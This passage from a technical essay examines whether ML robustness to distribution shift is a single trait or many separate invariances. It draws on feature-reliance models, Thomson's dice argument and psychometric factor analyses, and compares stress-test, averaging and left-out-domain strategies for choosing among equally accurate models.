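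A different approach targets all the clues in the second sentence at once. People who write these datasets often leave clues there that let a model guess the label without reading the first sentence. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) discourages models from using them by training the models to predict the first sentence from the second and the label. These models did better than ordinary ones in a synthetic test and on a wide range of existing datasets.

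This is evidence that removing one kind of bias can help on several datasets, but it is weaker evidence that robustness carries over between biases, because many of these datasets could contain the same kind of hint. HANS tests whether a model relies on words shared by the two sentences, so a model that ignores hints in the second sentence could still fail on it. Among the BERT copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained, the ranking on HANS was almost unrelated to the rankings on other stress tests.

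### Newer models and reworded prompts

Large language models often do a task from instructions alone, so researchers now also test them on changes to the prompt. Changing the prompt is a narrower shift than changing the dataset, because the question stays the same.

Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, compared robustness to adversarially altered text with robustness to text from new domains (product reviews and medical diagnoses). They tested two Llama 2 models and Mixtral, with and without two methods of cleaning up the input. The two kinds of robustness were unrelated in the smaller Llama model, negatively related in the larger one and positively related in Mixtral. These results resemble what Boglioni and colleagues found, but each comes from three versions of one model, too few to establish whether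 the relationship is positive or negative.

One method for making language models more robust has a model check the input for tampering and repair it before answering. On a test of altered prompts, this lowered the larger Llama model's accuracy from 77% to 58% but raised Mixtral's from 80% to 86%. A developer therefore can't assume a method that makes one model more robust will do the same for another, even on the same test.

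Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argued that robustness to rewording depends mostly on how well a model has mastered the task. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets, each in 24 versions that differed in wording, examples, random noise and other settings. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions.

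Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in this measure across models and datasets. Some link is inevitable, because a model that is nearly always right will usually give the same answer across versions. But if a model with 96% accuracy made its errors independently across the 24 versions, it would be right every time on only about 38% of the questions (0.96²⁴). On IMDB, a set of film reviews on which every model scored 95–97%, the models were consistent on 81–94% of the questions.

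On this account, a model that handles rewording well on an easy task may handle it badly on a hard one, which is a good reason to test prompt robustness on the task at hand. The account gives less support to the claim that models don't differ in robustness, because the datasets range from very easy to very hard, which makes the overall fit look tight.

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in their robustness to rewording. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the accuracy gap was 6 points and the consistency gap was 40. The fitted trend rises by about one point of consistency per point of accuracy, so accuracy explains little of either gap. The larger model was more robust than expected on both datasets,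 as we would expect if robustness to rewording carried over between tasks. But this is only one pair, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues chose it as an example of a large difference.

They also report that no type of change to the prompt was much harder than the others, and suggest that all of them act like random noise. Equal average difficulty doesn't show whether models rank the same way under each type. Two changes could each lower scores by five points on average and still produce different rankings.

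Training for consistent answers may not carry over to new tasks either. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) compares several methods for making models less sensitive to prompt wording. PPCL, which penalises a model for answering differently when the wording changes, was markedly less stable than another method on one set of held-out tests. The paper hypothesises that the penalty doesn't transfer to new tasks and prompt templates. Training on many templates did better, but largely because the test used templates the model had already seen, much as some image augmentations resembled the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

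## Is robustness one trait or many?

Rankings carried over between some shifts but not others, even among models trained in much the same way. Two general explanations for this lead to different expectations about an untested shift.

One view is that robustness is a single trait that helps under every shift. A network trained on broad data might learn to recognise a bird by its shape and parts, which would help whether the next picture is blurred, drawn or taken in another country. A 2020 result from Djolonga and colleagues fits this view. When they pretrained a large network on 13 million images instead of one million, and for ten times as long, its error fell by 20–30% on most of their shifted tests. More data of the same kind may not be enough, since Taori and colleagues and *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* both report that the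 size of the training set alone doesn't change effective robustness. In a variant of this view, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues take the common trait to be competence at the task, and they expect models to become robust to rewording on new tasks as they master them.

The other explanation is that a model has many separate invariances. An *invariance* is a kind of change in the input that doesn't affect the model's answer. A classifier that ignores colour isn't affected by a camera's colour cast, but ignoring colour doesn't help it with a rotated image. On this view, it is unsurprising that Wiles and colleagues found no method that was best under every kind of shift, or that removing one spurious feature from UrbanCars made models rely more on another.

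Both could be true to some degree, in which case the question is how much the common quality contributes.

### A small model of feature reliance

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a network relies on spurious feature k by an amount a_k, and that shift j disturbs that feature with strength w_jk. The shift then costs the network

$$L_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\,a_k$$

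points of accuracy. If the reliances vary independently and equally from one network to the next, the correlation between the costs of two shifts is

$$r_{12} = \frac{w_1\cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1\rVert\,\lVert w_2\rVert},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors.

Suppose retina models rely on the photograph's colour balance and on signs of the patient's age. A new camera disturbs only colour balance, so its weights are (1, 0). A new clinic has a slightly different camera and much older patients, so its weights are (0.6, 0.8), and its correlation with the new camera is 0.6. A shift in age alone has weights (0, 1) and a correlation of zero with the new camera, so the copy that handles the camera best is no more likely than any other to handle older patients well.

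Now add a common quality. Let each reliance be a_k = c + u_k, where c is the same for every feature in a given network and has variance g across networks, and the separate parts u_k are independent with variance 1. A network with good representations has a low c. The camera and age shifts still share no feature, but their costs now have a covariance of g, and each has a variance of g + 1. Their correlation is therefore

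$$r = \frac{g}{g+1}.$$

| Invented population | g | Correlation between shifts with no shared feature |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that differ only in their seed | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Networks trained by different methods | 1 | 0.50 |
| Public models of very different quality | 9 | 0.90 |

The features and the shifts are the same in every row. Public models were trained on different data and with different budgets, so c varies a lot between them. Copies trained identically except for the random seed differ mostly by chance. Agreement can therefore be high in a mixed collection and low among seeds.

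In a mixed collection of models, much of c may be general competence, so the relevant quantity for equally accurate models is the g that remains after controlling for in-distribution accuracy. For the thousand identical ResNets, most correlations between shifted tests were below 0.1. That would put g below about 0.11, or below 0.25 if noise made up half of the variance in the scores.

The common part also matters more when shifts are broad, because the separate parts average out over many features and c does not. If two shifts each disturb m features equally and share none of them, the correlation is gm/(gm + 1). With g at 0.1, that is 0.09 for shifts that disturb one feature each and 0.5 for shifts that disturb ten. Two broad tests can therefore agree fairly well even if neither predicts robustness to a narrow shift very well.

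Rankings reverse when the reliances have negative covariance. Suppose training only moves reliance from colour to age, keeping their total fixed. The network hurt most by the camera is then hurt least by the change in age, and the correlation is −1. If a fixed total is spread over m features in the same way, the correlation between any two is −1/(m − 1), which is only −0.11 for ten features. The average correlation among any m equally variable reliances can't be lower than −1/(m − 1), because the variance of their sum would otherwise be negative, so strong reversals are possible for particular pairs of features but not for all pairs at once.

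This model assumes that separate harms add up, but they may not in real networks. In the earlier example with three cues, a misleading object alone did not harm the ordinary model, but combining it with a misleading background made the model fail.

### Equally accurate networks with different weak points

In their 2020 paper on underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues analysed a network simple enough for exact formulas. It has one hidden layer,

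$$f_W(x) = \theta^\top \sigma(Wx),$$

where x is a list of d numbers and σ is a simple non-linear function. The first-layer weights W are random and never change. Training fits only θ, and the right answer is a linear function of the input, β₀ᵀx. When there are more hidden units than training examples, many choices of θ fit the data perfectly, and the analysis uses the smallest one.

For large networks and datasets, almost every random draw of W gives the same in-distribution error, but the networks make different errors. The mean squared difference between two networks' predictions is close to twice each network's mean squared error, as it would be if their errors were uncorrelated. This happens only when the network is large relative to its data. With few hidden units, different draws of W give nearly the same predictions.

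D'Amour and colleagues then shifted the data by adding the same small vector x₀ to every input. A network's response to such a change is approximately linear. Part of that response points along β₀, as it should, and the rest is irrelevant to the right answer. Call the irrelevant part v(W). If x₀ is perpendicular to β₀, the right answers don't change, and the shift adds

$$\bigl(v(W)\cdot x_0\bigr)^2$$

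to the network's mean squared error. To hurt a particular network as much as possible under this restriction, one points x₀ along that network's own v(W). Another network has a v(W) in a nearly unrelated direction, so the same shift barely affects it. In the examples that D'Amour and colleagues plot, the shift roughly triples the error of the network it was chosen to hurt and hardly changes that of an independent one. The shift can be tiny, too. With 10,000 inputs, a shift of length 1 changes no single input by more than about 0.04, while the inputs themselves are typically around 1.

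The paper deals with one shift at a time, but the formula also applies to two. If the irrelevant directions of different copies were scattered evenly, the added errors from two shifts would correlate at roughly the square of the cosine between the shifts. Two shifts with a cosine of 0.6 would have a correlation of about 0.36, and unrelated shifts would have one close to zero. Robustness would be a single trait here only if the copies' irrelevant parts all pointed the same way and differed just in length. Every shift would then rank the copies in the same order.

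This shows that invariances can be separate, and that equal accuracy doesn't require a common trait. It's a weaker guide to real shifts, because the first layer learns nothing and the shift is designed by someone who knows one network's weights, whereas a real shift such as a new camera isn't aimed at any particular network.

Training for robustness may give networks more similar weaknesses, though, which would make a common robustness trait among them more plausible. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) compares networks that predict brain responses equally well. The input changes that most affected one standard network were nearly unrelated to those that most affected another, with a cosine near zero. Networks trained for robustness shared more of these sensitive directions with one another, but only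 slightly more with the standard networks.

### General factors in test scores

Psychologists have argued over the same question about human intelligence. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general ability, g, to explain this. (This g is not the variance in the illustration.) According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's test scores.

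The first component is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that captures the most variance. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, and r isn't negative, its share is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}.$$

The first principal component of five standardized test scores would explain 20% of their variance if the tests were uncorrelated, and 60% if every pair correlated at 0.5. A large share therefore shows only that the tests correlate.

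Language models have a strong general factor as well. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found that it explains about 66% of the variance across 12 tests, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across ten benchmarks and 156 models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also reports a single factor on a public leaderboard, although scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which both depend heavily on knowledge, were more correlated than that factor could explain.

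Other analyses find several factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) finds separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), that study used only 29 models, and its comprehension factor correlated at 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two, so a broader general factor could still explain what the three share. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses six factors to describe performance on tasks that test how well models represent text as lists of numbers.

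A *bifactor* model allows for both kinds of factor. *AI Cartography* (2026) writes the score of model i on item j of benchmark k as

$$y_{ikj} = \lambda^{(g)}_{kj}\,g_i + \lambda^{(s)}_{kj}\,s_{ik} + \epsilon_{ikj},$$

where g_i is the model's general ability, s_ik is an unrelated ability specific to the benchmark, and the λs say how much each matters. This has the same structure as c and u_k in the illustration. *AI Cartography* describes it as untested on AI models, but Ilić and Gignac had already fitted a version. In their results, the general factor had an average weight of 0.81, and a narrower factor for knowledge, reading and writing had one of 0.50.

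All of these studies analyse accuracy, so their general factor is mostly overall competence, which one has to remove before asking about robustness. How one removes it matters a great deal. Krakauer found that one component explained 90% of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 models, partly because later models are better at everything. After he subtracted the trend over release dates, one component still explained 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive.

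He then removed the first component itself. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that gains in one ability come at the expense of others. But the calculation would produce negative correlations whether or not there is any trade-off. The component gave the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so after its removal each model's remaining scores add up to about zero, and five such scores have an average correlation of about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The same mistake would be easy to make with robustness scores, but removing in-distribution accuracy doesn't force the remaining correlations below zero, because it comes from a separate test.

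Krakauer also reports that the general factor has weakened, from 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among seven from the following six months. He attributes this to laboratories specialising after a period in which they all followed the same recipe. That is plausible, and g would also weaken in the illustration if models came to differ more in their separate parts. But the decline could also be chance, because 77% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.72, and the 95% interval around a single correlation of that size in seven models runs from about −0.07 to 0.96.

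The most direct analysis of robustness itself is still that of Djolonga and colleagues, who found a single component beyond ImageNet accuracy. To estimate what chance would produce, they shuffled each measure's scores among the models, which destroys any relationship between the measures.

If that component came from better representations, one might expect it to help on new tasks too. Djolonga and colleagues retrained their models on 19 other tasks, with 1,000 examples each. A model's average robustness correlated at 0.73 with its average performance on these tasks, but only at 0.12 after they subtracted its ImageNet accuracy from its robustness. This is mild evidence against the idea that better representations explain the component, because the interval around 0.12 runs from about −0.2 to 0.4, and they subtracted the accuracy itself instead of the robustness that accuracy predicts.

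### Thomson's dice

Even a clear general factor of robustness wouldn't prove that a common quality lies behind it. Thomson (1916) used dice to make this point against Spearman in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*.

Spearman's evidence was a pattern in the correlations. If one general ability is all that links a set of tests, any two columns of their correlation table are proportional to each other. Thomson built ten imaginary tests whose scores were the totals of various dice. There were 145 dice in all, of which 109 counted towards one test each and 36 towards several. No die counted towards more than five of the ten tests, so nothing ran through all of them. If two tests use n₁ and n₂ dice and have l of them in common, their scores correlate at

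$$r = \frac{l}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}.$$

One of his tests used 20 dice and another 21, with five in common, which gives 0.244.

Thomson and his students threw the 145 dice 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys, and applied Spearman's criterion to the results. Under this criterion, columns should correlate at 1 if there is a general factor. The four pairs of columns that qualified had an average correlation of 1.04, so the dice met the criterion even though they had no general factor. The correlation can exceed 1 because the formula corrects for sampling error.

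Thomson was careful about what followed from this. He had not shown that general ability is a fiction, only that the correlations couldn't distinguish it from many overlapping abilities. He also conceded that he had arranged the dice deliberately. *A Sampling Theory of Ability* (2016), the online edition of a book chapter on the dispute, answers that objection by showing that random overlap produces the pattern too. Suppose that each test draws at random on a large pool of small, independent abilities, and that two tests use shares p₁ and p₂ of the pool. By Thomson's formula, their correlation is about

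$$r_{12} = \frac{p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{p_1 p_2}} = \sqrt{p_1}\,\sqrt{p_2}.$$

A single general factor would produce exactly this table. If ten tests each use half of the pool of abilities, every correlation is 0.5 and the first component accounts for 55% of the variance, which is within the range for human tests. Yet all ten tests share only about one ability in a thousand.

The argument carries over to robustness if we replace the abilities with spurious features and the tests with shifts. Ten shifts that each disturb a random half of the features would produce the same strong general factor, even if how much a network relies on one feature were unrelated to how much it relies on any other.

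*A gaggle of g's* describes the dispute as rather one-sided, with Thomson and his supporters writing most of the papers. His model has nevertheless lasted. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) returned to it in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, after van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2006, in which abilities help one another develop.

### What would favour one view over the other

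The two explanations differ most for shifts that share no features. If there is a common quality, equally accurate models should still rank somewhat similarly on both shifts, whereas if there are only separate invariances, that agreement should fall to zero as the overlap does. One could plot the partial correlation between each pair of shifts against the pair's overlap and check whether the trend reaches zero at zero overlap. The overlap would have to be measured on other networks, for instance by testing how much training on one shift helps with the other. Otherwise the two quantities could agree just because they contain the same noise.

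Laugros and colleagues came close to doing this in 2021, when they grouped image corruptions by overlap. The average correlation between their categories was 0.10, which would correspond to a g of about 0.11 in the illustration, or less if ordinary accuracy had been removed. Most of the much higher agreement within categories would therefore come from shared features. The fine-tuned BERT copies show a similar pattern. Agreement is strong between different sentence types that test the same shortcut, but there is almost none between that shortcut and other weaknesses.

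However, these networks mostly had the same training data, so a general robustness trait that comes from broad data would hardly vary among them. A fairer test would compare equally accurate models with different pretraining data. The estimates from Shi and colleagues' results come closest to this, and they are mixed. After correction for both baselines, agreement between natural shifts remained in the YFCC mixtures but not in the LAION ones.

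Some interventions can also help distinguish a common quality from separate invariances. Training a network to ignore backgrounds changes one u_k and needn't affect c, so its failure to help with other features is only weak evidence against a common quality. Improving the pretraining data is more informative. If this raised accuracy under shift, at the same in-distribution accuracy, even for features the new data didn't cover, separate invariances would be a poor explanation. If the gains appeared only where the new data resembled the shifted test, as the drawings in web collections may resemble ImageNet-Sketch, a common quality wouldn't be needed to explain them.

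A weak common quality would be hard to detect. With g at 0.1, the correlation between two narrow, unrelated shifts is 0.09, and distinguishing an observed correlation of that size from zero takes about 470 independent models. Thomson had the same difficulty with people. The correlation tables produced by his dice and by a true general factor differed by 0.016 on average, and he estimated that telling them apart would take more than a thousand subjects.

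## Which tests should decide between equally accurate models when the deployment shift is unknown?

A clinic with ten equally accurate copies of a retina model has to pick one, whether robustness is one trait or many. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) points out that validation stays useful as long as it ranks the candidates in roughly the same order as deployment would. Deployment can be much harder than the test without changing that order, so the clinic's tests don't have to predict how accurate the chosen copy will be after a shift.

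The clinic has four main options, and each depends on a different assumption:

| Basis for the choice | When it works |
|---|---|
| One stress test | The deployment shift ranks the models much as this test does |
| Average over several tests | The deployment shift has something in common with the tested shifts in general |
| Worst score among several tests | The deployment shift will resemble the tested shift that the model handles worst, or a bad failure costs far more than ordinary errors |
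| A test matched to the likeliest shift | The developer has guessed the shift correctly and the test resembles it closely |

### What averaging buys

Suppose that every pair of shifts, including the unknown one, correlates at r across the candidates. Divide each test's scores by their standard deviation, so that all tests count equally. The average of k tests then has a covariance of r with the new shift and a variance of (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, so its correlation with the new shift is

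$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\,r}}.$$

| r | One test | Five tests | Twenty tests | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

As more tests are averaged, the correlation between their average and performance on the new shift approaches a limit of √r. Averaging removes effects specific to each test and keeps what the shifts share, but no number of other tests can predict effects specific to the new shift. In the earlier example of 50 models with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, if r is 0.2, selecting on one test gains about 1.1 points on the new shift. Selecting on five gains 1.8 and on twenty 2.2, out of a possible 5.4.

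These figures assume that the tests are no more alike than any other pair of shifts. Laugros and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.67 between corruptions in the same category. If the tests correlate that strongly with one another but still at only 0.2 with the new shift, the average of five tests correlates with the new shift at 0.23 and the average of twenty at 0.24, so a fifth kind of noise adds almost nothing. Correlations can also differ in sign, as Boglioni and colleagues found for language models, and tests that rank models in opposite orders partly cancel when averaged.

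A limited number of labelled photographs predicts performance under a new shift better when it covers more shifts. The noise in the average score depends on the total number of photographs, while the peculiarities of each shift average out. If r is 0.2 and noise makes up half of the variance on a test with 500 photographs from one camera, that test correlates at 0.14 with performance under a new shift, compared with 0.17 for a test with 100 photographs from each of five cameras.

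The tests on which models differ most can dominate a plain average of accuracy. The 50 ResNets that D'Amour and colleagues trained differ about eight times as much on pixelated images as on brightened ones, so averaging the two would rank the models almost exactly as accuracy on pixelated images alone would. Dividing each test's scores by their standard deviation corrects this, but it also magnifies the noise in tests on which the models barely differ, so it is better to drop those tests.

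Wenzel and colleagues found that the best predictors of performance on a new dataset were averages over two to eight other naturally shifted datasets. Their factor analysis suggests why corruptions were a poor substitute. One component appeared in almost every measure taken on naturally shifted data and in no other measures, and it was nearly absent from accuracy on corrupted or adversarial images. A developer who averages results over 15 corruptions may therefore get a good estimate of a factor that natural shifts don't share.

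### The worst score

A developer who fears a serious failure might choose the model whose worst score is highest. If scores are normally distributed and the correlation r between any two shifts is 0.2, the worst of five standardised scores correlates with the score on a new shift at 0.27, and the worst of twenty at 0.31. The average score correlates more strongly, at 0.33 for five tests and 0.41 for twenty, because it uses all the tests.

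When scores are raw accuracies, every model's worst score usually comes from the hardest test. The ResNet copies score much lower under changed contrast and motion blur than on pixelated images, so pixelation would almost never affect a choice based on worst scores, even though the copies differ most on pixelated images.

Judging a model by its worst score makes more sense when the tested groups are the ones it will be used on. In that situation, Yang and colleagues found that worst-class accuracy was a much better stopping rule than overall accuracy.

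Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a criterion that gives equal weight to the worst score and the average score. The data were PACS, which has pictures in four styles, and reviews of four kinds of product. Each style or product served in turn as the unseen target. For each training setting, Zaveri trained models on each pair of the other three and tested them on the one left out, which gave three scores to combine.

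Compared with choosing by ordinary validation, the criterion changed accuracy on the unseen target by −0.12 points on PACS (95% interval −1.03 to 0.83) and by −0.34 points on reviews (−0.65 to −0.05). Accuracy on the worst target was almost the same under both rules, at about 53% for PACS and 80% for reviews. The criterion put half its weight on the average, so these results don't show how well choosing by the worst score alone would work.

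### Selection by familiar, left-out and test domains

Zaveri's experiment belongs to research on domain generalisation, in which a model learns from several datasets, called domains, and then faces a new one. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to choose among 20 random training settings:

- **Familiar domains.** The developer sets aside part of each training domain and chooses the setting with the highest accuracy on these parts combined. This assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.
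- **A left-out domain.** For each setting, the developer trains one model without each domain in turn, tests it on the missing domain, and averages the results. The best setting then gets a final model trained on all the domains. This assumes that the training domains and the new one come from the same wider population.
- **The test domain.** The developer chooses by accuracy on data from the new domain itself. This is impossible when the shift is unknown, but it shows how much better the choice could have been.

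The table gives accuracy on the new domain for ordinary training.

| Dataset | Familiar domains | Left-out domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Average of all seven datasets | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Average without Coloured MNIST | 69.5% | 68.7% | 70.7% |

Choosing settings by accuracy on a left-out domain was worse on average, mostly because of Coloured MNIST. One likely reason is that the trial models learn from different data than the final model. Suppose colour indicates the right label 80% of the time in one available set and 10% in the other. A network trained on either set alone learns to use colour in a way that fails on the other. The settings that look best are then those under which a network learns very little, so the final network also learns little.

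On the other six datasets, the three criteria differ by only two points on average, though the right choice can add more than five, as on Terra Incognita. The criterion also changed how methods ranked. IRM, which looks for features that work equally well in every domain, came eighth of nine when the researchers selected models on familiar domains and second when they selected them on the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings.

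Some published comparisons still use information that a developer wouldn't have. *PEER pressure* (2025) tuned its settings on the test domain, as earlier work had, though it also reports results with a validation set made by altering training images. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye and colleagues selected models on the test domain for Coloured MNIST and CelebA, because very high accuracy on familiar domains can mean that a model relies on a spurious correlation. The reasoning is sound, but a developer facing an unknown shift can't expect to match results obtained this way.

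### Validation on a different shift

Another option is to validate on a shift that is similar but not identical to the expected one. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, provides validation sets of this kind. In iWildCam, its dataset of wildlife camera images, the training images come from 243 cameras, the validation images from 32 others and the test images from 48 more. The table compares final test performance after tuning on familiar data and after tuning on the shifted validation set, with standard deviations across runs in brackets.

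| Dataset | What is new in the test | Tuned on familiar data | Tuned on another shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 65.8 (4.9) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| iWildCam | Camera locations | 29.8 (0.6) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 31.9 (0.8) | 32.8 (0.5) |
| Amazon reviews | Reviewers | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.8 (0.8) |
| Py150 (computer code) | Code repositories | 67.9 (0.1) | 67.9 (0.1) |

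The shifted validation set never did noticeably worse, and it may have helped on three datasets. A sixth dataset, on poverty, showed no difference. The largest gain, on Camelyon17, is still uncertain because its standard error is about 2.5 points with ten runs per condition. That gain also came with a drop in accuracy at familiar hospitals from 98.7% to 93.2%, so the developer wasn't choosing between equally accurate models.

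*WILDS* suggests why its results may differ from those of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. Its datasets tend to have many more domains, while theirs have a few that can be as different as cartoons and photographs. A model's results on images from one wildlife camera are a reasonable guide to its results on another camera's images, but its results on cartoons may not be a reasonable guide to its results on photographs.

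Zaveri later ran a stricter test of left-out domains. He developed a rule on two datasets, then fixed it before testing it on two others, Terra Incognita and SVIRO (computer-generated pictures of car rear seats). The rule kept the 16 of 64 training settings with the best ordinary validation scores. From these, it chose the setting with the highest value of average accuracy on left-out domains minus the standard deviation across those domains.

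The rule gained an average of 0.10 points over ordinary validation alone, with an interval from −0.69 to 0.96. It did better on five of the 14 unseen domains and worse on nine, with differences ranging from −4.3 to +2.7 points. Yet in all 14 cases, the chosen setting scored better on the left-out domains than the setting it replaced.

These two datasets should have favoured such a rule, because Wenzel and colleagues found that in-distribution accuracy was a poor guide to shifted accuracy on both. However, their networks each learned from a single domain, while Zaveri's learned from three or nine. The rule won five times and lost three when it picked a setting ranked second to eighth by ordinary validation, but it lost all six times when it picked one ranked ninth to sixteenth. Zaveri noticed this pattern only afterwards, but it suggests comparing only candidates whose in-distribution accuracy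 is very close.

Luck in training may also have hidden a real advantage, since the better setting depended on the random seed in 11 of the 14 domains. A left-out-domain trial scores a training setting using models that the developer then discards, so it can't identify a lucky seed. A clinic that stress-tests ten finished copies is scoring the models it might use. Zaveri's result is therefore a reason not to assume that a plausible rule works, but it is weaker evidence about stress tests on finished models.

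### A check to run first

A developer with several stress tests can find out whether they predict one another before relying on them. The check leaves out one shift at a time:

1. Collect candidates with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy.
2. Set one shift aside and choose the candidate with the best average on the others.
3. Subtract the candidates' average score on the missing shift from the chosen model's score there.
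4. Repeat for every shift and average the differences.

For m shifts, with s_j(i) the score of candidate i on shift j and c_j the candidate chosen without that shift, the result is

$$G = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(s_j(c_j) - \bar{s}_j\bigr).$$

The average s̄_j is the expected score of a randomly chosen model, so a G near zero means the tests have not helped. If the candidates differ in ordinary accuracy, the baseline should instead be the score of the model chosen by ordinary validation.

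The check has to leave out closely related tests together. If it leaves out Gaussian noise but keeps shot noise, it measures only how well robustness to one kind of noise predicts robustness to another.

The estimate will be imprecise with few shifts. In the example with 50 models and r at 0.2, five shifts give an expected G of about 1.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 even if the five results are independent. Twenty shifts give an expected G of 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.5. Correlating the average of the remaining tests with the left-out test uses all the candidates and gives a steadier estimate, but it can mislead about the best candidates.

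In Zaveri's development data, averaged over the two datasets, plain accuracy on left-out domains had a rank correlation of 0.82 with accuracy on the target, compared with 0.75 for the version that subtracts the standard deviation. Yet the setting chosen by plain accuracy fell 2.1 points short of the best of the 64, while the one chosen by the other version fell only 1.2 points short. A criterion can rank the bad settings well and still get the top few wrong, so both the correlation and G are worth reporting.

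The check also loses its value if a developer tries many rules and keeps the one with the highest G. Zaveri picked the best of ten rules on three datasets and applied it to the fourth. On average, the chosen rule did 0.4 points worse than ordinary validation.

### Matching tests to known risks

Some shifts are predictable. A clinic that knows it will replace its camera next year can ask for sample photographs from the new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly argue that anyone who really needed to classify cartoons would start by collecting a small labelled set.

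However, a test can match a shift's description and still be a poor guide to robustness under that shift. Synthetic blur was a good stand-in for real blur, but tests of longer sentences in different datasets agreed poorly with one another.

When the deployment shift is unknown, a developer has to guess it to choose a matched test, so the test's value depends on how often the guess is right. Suppose a matched test correlates at 0.6 with performance under the deployment shift if the guess is right and at 0.2, like any other test, if it is wrong. On average, it then predicts that performance better than the mean score on five general tests if the guess is right more than a third of the time, and better than the mean score on twenty if it is right slightly more than half the time.

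The developer can also use both, by adding the matched test score to the standardised average of five other tests with equal weight. This table shows how that sum correlates with the deployment shift when r is 0.2.

| Basis for the choice | Right guess | Wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Matched test | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Average of five other tests | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Both, equally weighted | 0.57 | 0.33 |

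Combining the matched test with the general tests does almost as well as the better of the two, whether the guess about the deployment shift is right or wrong, so the objection is a reason to add general tests while keeping the matched one. This depends on r being above zero, which the check is meant to test. If the general tests have nothing in common with each other or with the deployment shift, adding them lowers the correlation from 0.60 to 0.42 when the guess is right and gains nothing when it is wrong. In that case, the developer should use the matched test alone.
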